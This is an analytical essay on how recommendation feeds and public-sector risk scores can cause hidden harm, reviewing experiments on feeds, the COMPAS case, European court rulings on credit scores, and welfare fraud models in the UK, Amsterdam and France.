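An experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms shows how strong the first loop can be. In spring 2022 the platform recruited 28 celebrities to record clips urging viewers to go to bed. Between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. it raised their ranking score for a random tenth of its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) followed 200,000 users, half of them from that tenth. About 18 percent of the users in that half received a clip, compared with 2 percent of the others.

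Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent during the week of the campaign, and total use by 2.18 percent. Engagement stayed higher for several weeks after the platform removed the boost.

Luo and colleagues think the system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrities. It rarely showed them celebrity videos, so, like the refused borrower, they had little chance to prove the estimate wrong. The reminder gave them something to react to, and the system learned from their reactions and recommended more celebrity entertainment.

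Discovery plausibly explains how the effect began, because each treated user got at most one boosted clip, which is unlikely to have created a lasting interest in celebrities. The later weeks are more ambiguous, because by then people were seeing more celebrity videos every day and some may have got into the habit of watching them. Either way, the campaign was meant to reduce use, but its data helped train a system designed to increase it.

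### Random feeds in India

If feeds create harmful tastes, removing personalisation should weaken those tastes. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, tested this on an Indian platform similar to TikTok, with about 200 million users. For a randomly chosen group, the platform replaced the personalised feed with posts picked at random. Kalra focused on toxic posts, which she defined as political posts that Google's Perspective software rated as abusive and that tended to attack India's Muslim minority.

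Over a month, users with random feeds saw 27 percent fewer toxic posts than the control group, whose members saw 19 on average. They also spent 35 percent less time on the platform and viewed 14 percent fewer posts overall. So about half of the fall in toxic views came from people using the app less, and the toxic share of the posts they viewed fell by only about 15 percent.

The number of toxic posts users shared fell by 20 percent, less than the fall in views. Users had become 18 percent more likely to share each toxic post they saw. (The two averages alone would imply a rise of about 10 percent, so the 18 percent figure probably averages users' individual rates.) The heaviest viewers of toxic posts drove the result. Their toxic views fell by 49 percent but their toxic shares by only 34 percent, partly because they went looking for posts that the feed no longer supplied. People who had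 seen very little toxic content now saw about 13 toxic posts a month instead of 10, but did not share more of them.

Both groups behaved as if their tastes were already fixed. A survey of about 8,000 users likewise found no difference in political attitudes. Kalra estimates from a model of users' behaviour that cutting a user's exposure to toxic posts by 1 percent reduces their toxic sharing by only 0.16 percent. The heaviest viewers also reported spending more time on other apps, where their feeds were presumably still personalised.

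Two versions of Kalra (2024) report different sample sizes. The November 2024 version describes 5 million users, with 1 million in the treated group and 4 million in the control group. The March 2025 version describes 8 million, of whom 2 million were treated. The main percentages are identical in both, which would be surprising if 3 million people had been added to the analysis, so the estimates may come from a smaller subsample common to both. The versions also differ on the survey's precision. Kalra first wrote that the survey could rule out an improvement of 1 percentage point on an index of progressive attitudes, and later that it could rule out changes in attitudes as small as 5 points. Either sample is large enough for the results on viewing and sharing, but the null result on attitudes is less precise than it first appeared.

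Kalra's evidence favours the view that algorithms learn users' tastes rather than change them, at least over one month. It can't rule out that years of personalised feeds had helped form those tastes before the experiment began, and a month of random posts would be a weak test of whether they could fade.

### What creators learn to make

The design of the Indian experiment also excludes the third loop. The platform changed the feeds of only about 1 percent of its users, so creators had no reason to change what they made. Kalra treats this as an advantage because it isolates the users' response. But such an experiment can show that a feed barely affects its users even if the same ranking, applied to everyone, is transforming what people post.

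The evidence on creators is much thinner. Facebook's staff were in a position to know the effects of its 2018 change, but their warning is testimony rather than measurement. Wei, Yang and Chen (2026) measured creators' reward in views in *Auditing Engagement Incentives in the Kidfluencer Ecosystem*. They used language models to label YouTube videos from channels built around children, and compared videos within the same channel. Videos with emotional bait, such as a title or thumbnail that exaggerates a child's distress, had 65.6 percent more views than the rest. Videos in which children performed scripted scenes for the camera had 56 percent more. Product placement brought no significant gain.

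Comparing videos within a channel rules out the explanation that popular channels simply use more bait, but parents may save the dramatic titles for their most eventful videos, and a crying child on a thumbnail would attract clicks even on a site with no recommendations. Wei and colleagues had view counts, not YouTube's ranking scores, so they can't separate the algorithm's effect from the audience's preferences. They also didn't test whether channels make more of what succeeds. To show that, researchers would have to follow creators after a change in the ranking formula, or after a video did well by luck, and see whether their next videos changed.

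### Does YouTube lead people to extremes?

The most famous version of the second loop is the YouTube "rabbit hole", in which someone watches an ordinary political video and the recommendations gradually lead to extremists. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues looked for this pattern in the web browsing of more than 300,000 Americans between 2016 and 2019. They found that far-right videos had a small audience that also tended to visit similar websites. They found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused the viewing.

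Annie Chen and colleagues combined a survey with browsing records from 1,181 Americans in 2020. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small number of people who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. Non-subscribers rarely saw recommendations for them and rarely followed the ones they saw.

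Both studies suggest that YouTube mostly served an existing demand. That can still do harm, because a subscriber who keeps getting recommendations for an extremist channel is less likely to drift away from it. YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend less "borderline" content, so Chen and colleagues studied a system that the company had already tried to fix. Hosseinmardi and colleagues covered the earlier years, but they couldn't see what YouTube had recommended, so they had to infer the influence of recommendations from people's browsing.

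In a later study, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to observe the algorithm's contribution directly, using automated accounts they call counterfactual bots. Each bot first watched the videos a real person had watched. Some bots then continued with that person's choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had chosen, and the difference was greatest for the heaviest viewers of partisan videos. When a bot switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, while the home page adapted more slowly.

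This is the strongest evidence against the rabbit-hole theory, because it compares the algorithm with what the same person chose freely. But these people had already used YouTube for years, so it is difficult to rule out that earlier recommendations had shaped their tastes. If so, the comparison with bots would count that influence as the users' own preference.

### What simulated users can show

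Researchers increasingly use simulated accounts because they don't need a platform's cooperation. In an audit published in 2025, Jinyi Ye and colleagues ran 120 of them on X around the 2024 presidential election. They gave some accounts a political leaning by choosing whom they followed, and gave the others none. X's algorithm showed left- and right-leaning accounts more posts from their own side, and showed new accounts with no leaning a feed that tilted to the right. But the accounts never liked or clicked on anything, so the algorithm had little to learn from.

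In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had language models operate 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting on election day in November 2024. Each account had one of 14 personas, built from census data and surveys of political opinion, and the model decided whether that persona would like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The accounts browsed both the algorithmic and chronological feeds and saw more than 200,000 posts.

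The algorithm amplified political, toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts compared with the chronological feed, but did not significantly amplify left-leaning ones. Personas on both sides saw more right-leaning posts than in their chronological feeds, and right-leaning personas saw fewer left-leaning ones. The toxicity result fits what Milli and colleagues found with real Twitter users in 2023.

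The method's main advantage is control. Morosini and colleagues could give two accounts the same persona but tell X that one was 25 and the other 55, which no study of real people could do. On average, changing the stated age, gender or location made almost no difference. These changes did matter for particular personas, about twice as often as chance would produce, but the direction varied, so an audit that reported only the average would have missed the effect.

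The results still describe how X responds to certain patterns of behaviour, and real people may not behave that way. A language model simulating a conservative retiree may exaggerate that person's tastes, and the algorithm will then return a feed that is exaggerated in the same way. Simulated accounts also can't show how many real users get such feeds. An audit could find a path to extremist videos that almost nobody takes, and the YouTube studies suggest that this is roughly what happened with some earlier warnings.

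The personas can't test the second loop, in which feeds change people's tastes. Morosini and colleagues fixed each persona's opinions in advance so that any difference between feeds had to come from X, and a persona with fixed opinions can't acquire a taste, however many posts it sees. To find out whether feeds change people, researchers have to experiment on people.

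## How secrecy and complexity keep harm out of sight

Researchers need a platform's help to experiment on its feed, and claimants who want to dispute a score need to know how the institution reached it. Opacity hinders both. In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced it to three sources: deliberate secrecy, most people's lack of technical knowledge, and models too complex for even an expert to follow. A fourth source, which Burrell does not list, is that many people never learn that an algorithm has judged them.

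| Source | What it hides | From whom | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Inputs, weights, thresholds, test results | Everyone outside the institution or vendor | Publication, or inspection by a court or regulator |
| Lack of technical knowledge | The meaning of documents that are available | Claimants, lawyers, judges, politicians | Plain explanations and independent experts |
| Complexity | Why this person got this score | Everyone, including the designers | A simpler model; in part, tests that change one input at a time |
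| Lack of notice | The existence of the score | The person scored, and sometimes the caseworker | Telling them |

Publishing a complex model doesn't make it understandable. Suppose a lender's model averages the results of 500 decision trees, each of which checks a dozen facts about an applicant. The lender could publish all 500, and its own engineers might still be unable to explain why Nadia scored 612. Simple rules, in turn, don't prevent harm from secrecy. Michigan's MiDAS used rules that anyone could have followed, but people still went bankrupt over accusations they hadn't seen.

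People who aren't told that an algorithm is at work can also blame the wrong cause. Motahhare Eslami and colleagues (2015) studied 40 Facebook users, 25 of whom did not know that Facebook filtered their feeds. Some had assumed that friends whose posts never appeared were keeping their distance.

### A secret score in a Wisconsin court

In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing a traffic officer. The judge received a background report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge referred to the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison.

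Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated its formula as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score without knowing how the company calculated it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016), reasoning that he could check the questionnaire answers and public records behind the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. Loomis could therefore check whether COMPAS had counted his arrests correctly, but not how much each arrest had added to his score.

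The court did bar judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required background reports to warn judges that the formula is secret and that some studies question its treatment of minority offenders. A judge who reads this warning has reason to be careful but cannot tell from it whether a particular defendant's score is too high or too low.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, yet the majority had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief.

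Complexity was probably the smallest obstacle to scrutinising COMPAS. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) compared it with a model that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, and was simple enough to read aloud in court. On records from Broward County, Florida, the two were about equally accurate, at roughly 65 percent for COMPAS and 67 percent for the simpler model.

### What European courts require

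The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. It also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have settled much of how these rules apply to scores.

The first concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after seeing their SCHUFA score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied the score and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the duty to explain the decision would fall on the lender, which lacked the necessary information, rather than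 on the agency that had it.

The second began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to that customer's data, in a form the customer can understand. Handing over a formula is not enough. The court suggested explaining how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might tell a customer that three years at the same address instead of one would have been enough to pass the check.

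An explanation like this avoids the problem of complexity for one applicant, but it can't show whether the score treats a whole group badly, because that requires results from many people.

Trade secrets can still limit what the customer sees, but the company can't decide by how much. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests. The ruling also bars national laws, such as Austria's, that normally refuse access when a trade secret is at stake. Loomis had no comparable procedure, and Northpointe could keep the formula from the judges as well as from him.

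Both rulings depend on the score playing a decisive part. If a caseworker really weighs the evidence, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply. Neither ruling binds British courts, because both came after the UK had left the EU.

### What the UK benefits department has disclosed

DWP at first published almost nothing about the model that scores requests for Universal Credit advances. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, it refused to release trial results because "fraudulent actors could use" them. Its annual report later mentioned a fairness analysis but left out the results. Public Law Project, a legal charity, complained about the omission in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. The charity eventually obtained an analysis from February 2024 through a freedom of information request.

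According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, DWP's 11-page analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP had blacked out the details, so readers could not tell which groups the model treated worse. The analysis concluded that the disparities did "not translate to any immediate concerns of discrimination or unfair treatment". DWP had not tested for disparities by race or sex, but said it had no immediate concerns about those either because its safeguards covered everyone.

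The Public Accounts Committee, a group of Members of Parliament (MPs) that scrutinises government spending, found that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*. The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reports that DWP promised to publish its analysis, and that a senior official said teams not running the system would oversee the work. The analysis DWP published in July 2025 finally included figures. Each number below compares a group with a reference group, and a referral counts as correct if a caseworker then refused the payment.

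| Group | Reference group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP regards a result as good if both numbers fall on the same side of 1, so it accepted the figures for couples. This test is odd, because a flag on a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be right as a flag on a single person, which suggests that the model flagged too many couples for the amount of fraud among them. DWP counted nationality as a problem, although flags on non-UK nationals were right about as often as flags on UK nationals. Honest non-UK nationals were still more than twice as likely to face a check, but that is an unfair burden rather than a sign of inaccuracy.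 Nobody outside DWP could have made either point from the blacked-out version.

DWP still could not test for differences by race, sex or most other characteristics protected by equality law, because too few of the people the model flagged had answered its equality questionnaire. Staff from the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights, saw classified information on a visit to DWP and were satisfied that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. That is consistent with a referral rate 2.27 times as high, because other details of a claim can carry similar information, as patients' past care did in the hospital score. The IMA can't publish what it saw, so others can't check its conclusion.

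In December 2025 DWP added the model to the government's public register of algorithmic tools. It cited an exemption for information that could hamper crime prevention and withheld 17 of the entry's fields, by the count in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026). These include the model's version and how often DWP uses it, although Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* had already put the number of people scored at around a million a year. Trendall reports that the register gives people no way to dispute the exemption before a regulator, as they can in a freedom of information case.

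Neither the register entry nor the July 2025 assessment gives the number of requests the model flagged, so outsiders can't work out how much it harmed honest people. Sir Peter Schofield, DWP's top official, told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected (Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). If one flag in three was right, the model also flagged about 14,000 honest requests, and if one in twenty was right, about 133,000. The median delay for a flagged request that staff approved was only one day, but an advance is for people who can't wait for their first payment.

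DWP's claim that the model is about three times as effective as a control sample is also hard to check. DWP made the sample by combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample had been high-risk, the model could be at most twice as effective, because the sample's fraud rate would be at least half that of the high-risk group. DWP presumably took the same fraction of each group, or reweighted the results, but its description doesn't make this clear.

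### Three statements about three uses

In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many benefit claims had been referred for investigation by AI or machine-learning models each year since 2023, what share of the referrals proved right, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures. It said that the Department for Work and Pensions does not use such models to "refer claims directly for fraud investigation".

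The reply may well be accurate, because the advances model sends a request to a caseworker who decides whether to pay, and that is not the same as opening a fraud investigation. But a reader could easily conclude that DWP doesn't use AI to look for fraud, even though its own register entry describes the model's output as the probability that an advance is fraudulent. DWP could also have given figures. It had published the age comparisons a year earlier and had since sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness, listed in the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

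Four weeks after the reply, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing an AI model for another task, helping to choose cases for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether existing Universal Credit claims are correct. DWP says that staff will make all the decisions. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports that reviewers had checked more than a million claims by March 2025, so a model that helps choose cases could affect many people.

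| Statement | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness analysis, February 2024 | No "immediate concerns of discrimination or unfair treatment" | Scoring of requests for an advance, before payment |
| Answer to Parliament, 22 October 2026 | No AI used to "refer claims directly for fraud investigation" | Direct referrals to fraud investigators |
| Live test, as IBTimes UK reported it on 19 November 2026 | AI used "to identify Universal Credit claims for review" | Selection of existing claims for a check |

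The three statements are consistent with each other, but a claimant would see this only if they knew the difference between an advance, a case review and a fraud investigation.

Outsiders often have to guess which terms DWP uses before they can get an answer. According to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, DWP told Parliament in 2025 that it did not use the term "algorithmic fraud detection tool", and that the advances model was its only machine-learning model in live use at scale. Yet Counsel's *Good decision making* describes another tool DWP runs, which gives every housing benefit recipient a risk score. A question about machine learning might not cover that tool.

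Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, studied 51 freedom of information requests about DWP's fraud systems and found terms such as "data matching", "machine learning" and "AI" used interchangeably. DWP fully answered seven requests and partly answered 24. In four cases it released documents only after the requester complained to the information regulator, and people who asked for the same material without complaining did not get it. The sample covers only requests made through one public website, but it suggests that access depended partly on persistence and legal knowledge.

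### Who answers for a wrong score

Vendors, agencies and caseworkers usually share the work of scoring people, so each can blame another when a score is wrong. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. SCHUFA said that lenders made the decisions. In Michigan, a consultant recommended averaging wages, the agency wrote the rules and a contractor coded them. Loomis faced a company that kept its formula secret and a judge who later said he would have given the same sentence without the score. DWP reports no third-party involvement in the advances model, which should make responsibility for that model clearer, but it shares the work of Targeted Case Reviews with a contractor, TP.

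Institutions often reply that a person always makes the final decision, but this protects people only if that person catches the system's mistakes. People tend to accept a computer's output too readily, which is called automation bias, and much of the evidence for it comes from medicine. Kate Goddard and colleagues (2012) pooled studies of software that advises clinicians and found that wrong advice made a wrong decision 26 percent more likely than no advice did.

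Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Expertise helped, but the accuracy of very experienced radiologists still fell from 82 percent to 46 percent when the suggestion was wrong.

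Public officials don't always defer in this way. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more than identical advice from a human expert. In one experiment with members of the public, participants were more willing to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a national scandal over discriminatory benefit checks had just made them wary.

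In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores calls to a child-abuse hotline, and for a time a fault caused it to display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. Staff could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. Reviewers probably correct a score more often when they have good independent evidence than when the score is most of what they have.

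To guard against automation bias, DWP sensibly doesn't show caseworkers the risk rating or tell them that the model made a referral. It also mixes in other requests as a control. Staff can't defer to a score they don't know about, although they may still suspect any request sent to them for review.

The same defence makes the lack of notice worse, because caseworkers who don't know that a model picked out a request can't tell the claimant. DWP's privacy policy mentions that it may use AI, but claimants can't learn from it what happened in their own case. Caroline Selman of Public Law Project told Trendall that people need this information to exercise their rights. DWP could give it to claimants after the decision, so that caseworkers still wouldn't know while deciding.

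### Why researchers need a platform's data

Feeds are harder to study from outside than scores, because no two users see the same one. Suppose 1,000 of the million posts on a platform promote dangerous diets. If the algorithm ranks them so low that hardly anyone sees them, they do little harm. If it shows them every day to the same 5,000 people, the posts could do serious harm. A researcher who collected every public post couldn't tell which was happening, because the posts are identical in both cases. The researcher would need records of who saw what, and also a comparison group to learn whether the posts changed anyone.

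Companies have sometimes shared data voluntarily, but they can stop. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to track popular posts. Platforms also keep much of their own research private, including studies of teenagers.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to provide some of this access. Qualifying researchers can request data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also apply for internal data to study systemic risks, which include harm to elections, public health and minors. A platform may object that a request would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide the data. The detailed rules mention A/B test results as data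 that researchers might request. In these tests, a company tries out features on random groups of users. The results could be the most useful data because they already contain a comparison group.

Enforcement has so far centred on public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. One of the three breaches was obstructing researchers, partly through terms of service that barred them from collecting public data automatically. The others concerned X's blue checkmarks and its advertising archive. In October 2025 the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too burdensome for researchers to access public data, often leaving them with partial or unreliable data. Companies can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission makes a final decision.

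The DSA lets researchers request data that a platform already holds, but even a platform that complies fully doesn't have to run new experiments for them. For example, if a company has never tested a chronological feed on a random group of teenagers, it has no results from such a test to share.

### When secrecy is justified

Privacy is a good reason to withhold some data. A log of everything a person has watched can reveal their illnesses, politics or sexuality, and researchers can misuse such records. An academic's personality quiz collected data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, and that data reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Vetting researchers and having them work on secure computers are reasonable precautions. But a formula or a table of error rates need not identify anyone, so privacy is a poor reason to withhold either.

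Commercial value is a weaker reason for secrecy when a score affects someone's liberty. A company that spent years on a formula has a legitimate interest in keeping it from competitors, but it can still show the formula to a court in confidence, as the Austrian ruling requires. The COMPAS formula may also have contained little worth protecting, since two facts about a defendant predicted re-arrest equally well in the Broward County comparison. DWP can't easily use the commercial argument for the advances model, because it doesn't sell the model.

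The most serious argument for secrecy is that people who know a rule can game it. X's users write posts to attract replies because replies raise a post's rank. X nevertheless published its weights and now tries to label the posts that exploit them. A benefits office has more to lose, because if it published an exact list of inputs and the threshold, organised fraudsters could test false applications against the model until one passed.

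Amnesty International, the human rights group, replies that people can't change traits such as race or disability in order to cheat, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny*. This only partly answers the argument for secrecy, since a fraudster can lie about these traits on a form, and DWP says that fraudsters do misrepresent their circumstances. But that argument is much weaker for results than for inputs and thresholds. Officials said the figures blacked out in the 2024 analysis would help people game the system, yet the next year DWP published the equivalent figures by age and nationality and kept the model running. DWP still withholds the model's version number, which seems even less useful to a fraudster.

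## Whether disclosure and audits reveal the harm

If secrecy were the main cause of harm, opening a system to inspection should greatly reduce the harm. Amsterdam is a good test of this because the city gave journalists a welfare model's code and documentation before the model had affected any applicants.

An algorithm that the Dutch government used to profile parents receiving childcare benefits contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 of them, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how Amsterdam set out to do better with a model called Smart Check.

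### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank records and make unannounced home visits. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted the Smart Check algorithm to make that decision instead, so that investigators would look into fewer applications and find problems in a larger share of them. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

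The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which separately calculates how much each fact about an applicant contributes to their score and then adds up the contributions, so a reader can see what raised the score. It used 15 facts, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

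The label was less satisfactory. The model learned which applications were "investigation worthy" from about 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that its staff had interpreted this term subjectively. Smart Check therefore predicted the judgement of city employees as a proxy for real errors in applications. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people.

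The city consulted its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, among others, and they approved, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients, objected. The council persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022 it called for the whole experiment to end, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

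### One model, two kinds of unfairness

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one to be wrongly flagged, and men were 14 percent more likely than women.

Whether the original model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants depends on the measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports published error rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, so readers can calculate what would happen to 1,000 applicants from each group.

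| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy applicants | 470 | 597 |
| Correctly flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| False positive rate: share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Suppose two applicants, Samira, who is not Dutch, and Pieter, who is, have both filled in their forms correctly. Samira has a 44 percent chance of being flagged and Pieter a 26 percent chance, so the model looks unfair to Samira. But among flagged applicants, those who are Dutch are more likely to have filled in their forms correctly. By that measure the model is unfair to Dutch applicants, because it flags them on weaker grounds.

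The two measures disagree because the groups have different base rates. As before, write b for the base rate, c for the share of true cases the model catches and f for the false positive rate. Then

correct flags / wrong flags = b / (1 − b) × c / f

If c and f are the same for both groups, the group with the higher b must have more correct flags for each wrong one. The share of wrong flags can then be equal only if the base rates are equal, or if the model never flags anyone wrongly. (A model that catches nobody would also qualify.)

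For example, suppose the city had given non-Dutch applicants the same c and f as Dutch applicants, about 44 percent and 26 percent. The model would then flag 265 of the 1,000 non-Dutch applicants correctly and 104 wrongly. Samira and Pieter would face the same risk of a wrong flag. However, 28 percent of flags on non-Dutch applicants would be wrong, compared with 40 percent of flags on Dutch applicants. The gap between those two percentages would be nearly twice as wide as before.

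Researchers proved general versions of this result during an argument over COMPAS, the secret score in the Loomis case. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among Florida defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Both were largely right about the numbers, but they disagreed about which measure to judge the score by.

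When base rates differ, an imperfect model can't equalise every measure of bias across groups at once, but a more accurate model could reduce two kinds of bias together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the trade-off when it claims that reducing one kind of bias will "invariably" increase another.

Amsterdam chose a third measure, the share of each group that was wrongly flagged. This was 13.7 percent for Dutch applicants and 17.7 percent for non-Dutch applicants. The city sensibly wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, but this measure also depends on how many people in each group have nothing to investigate. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch figure to 13.7 percent, Samira would still have had a 34 percent chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26 percent for Pieter.

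All of these measures also depend on the investigators' labels being correct. If investigators were wrong about one in ten of the non-Dutch applicants they labelled investigation-worthy, the share of wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants would rise from 33 to about 40 percent, the same as for Dutch applicants. A modest prejudice in the labels could therefore explain all of the apparent unfairness to Dutch applicants, and even full access to the model would not reveal it. The base rates in the table are far above 7 percent, so the figures probably come from a sample with an unusually large share of suspicious cases.

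### The pilot

To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whom staff had labelled as worth investigating, and more to non-Western applicants whom staff had cleared. For Western applicants it did the reverse. The retrained model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of both groups, and in internal tests it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

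Lighthouse Reports later found two side effects. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of wrong flags had grown, as expected from the arithmetic. The model had also become less fair to full-time parents, who were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the city had not tested for this.

In the summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people to investigators than before, and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

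The model may have flagged too many applicants because half of the cases in its training data were suspicious, a higher share than among ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold to compensate. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 90 of the men and 110 of the women, the difference would be 22 percent, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The published accounts give no margins of error, so the evidence that the bias reversed is weaker than the evidence that the correction failed to carry over to new applicants.

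Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The journalists' audit shows how outsiders can test a model without seeing anyone's file. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote the tests, and officials ran them on the real data and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls this a first, as far as the journalists know. They had to trust the city, which could have invented the totals. They saw no sign that it had, though it couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

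The official public record is much less informative. City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch algorithm register, lists the model as out of use but still claims that it treats most groups more equally than the existing process and picks cases better than staff do. The entry was last changed in September 2025, but the pilot had contradicted both claims two years earlier. A citizen who relied on the register would learn what the city had hoped the model would do and that it was no longer in use, but not why the city stopped using it.

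### The French family benefits score

CNAF, the French agency whose score covers more than 13 million households, resisted disclosure for years. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the agency is more likely to have overpaid the household, according to a court application published by Amnesty International (2024). The score is meant to predict overpayments of more than €600 over at least six months, whether they result from fraud or an honest mistake on a form.

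La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group, asked for the model's code, but CNAF refused to release the version in use. In December 2022 the state commission on access to documents accepted that the law protected that version from disclosure because the model could reveal fraud. CNAF did release parts of older versions, and it told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model for bias. In October 2024 La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations took the agency to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

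A year later, CNAF's own statisticians studied which households the score selected. The agency gave the study to its ethics committee, which includes some of the plaintiffs, and they submitted it to the court. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique* quotes these figures for the model then in use.

| Household | Share of all recipients | Share of the top 5% of scores | Share of checks triggered by the score, 2024 |
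|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the minimum income | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| Single parent | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| One adult, a foreign national | 8% | 21% | 23% |
| Receives an allowance for a disabled child | 3.1% | 5.1% | 5.9% |

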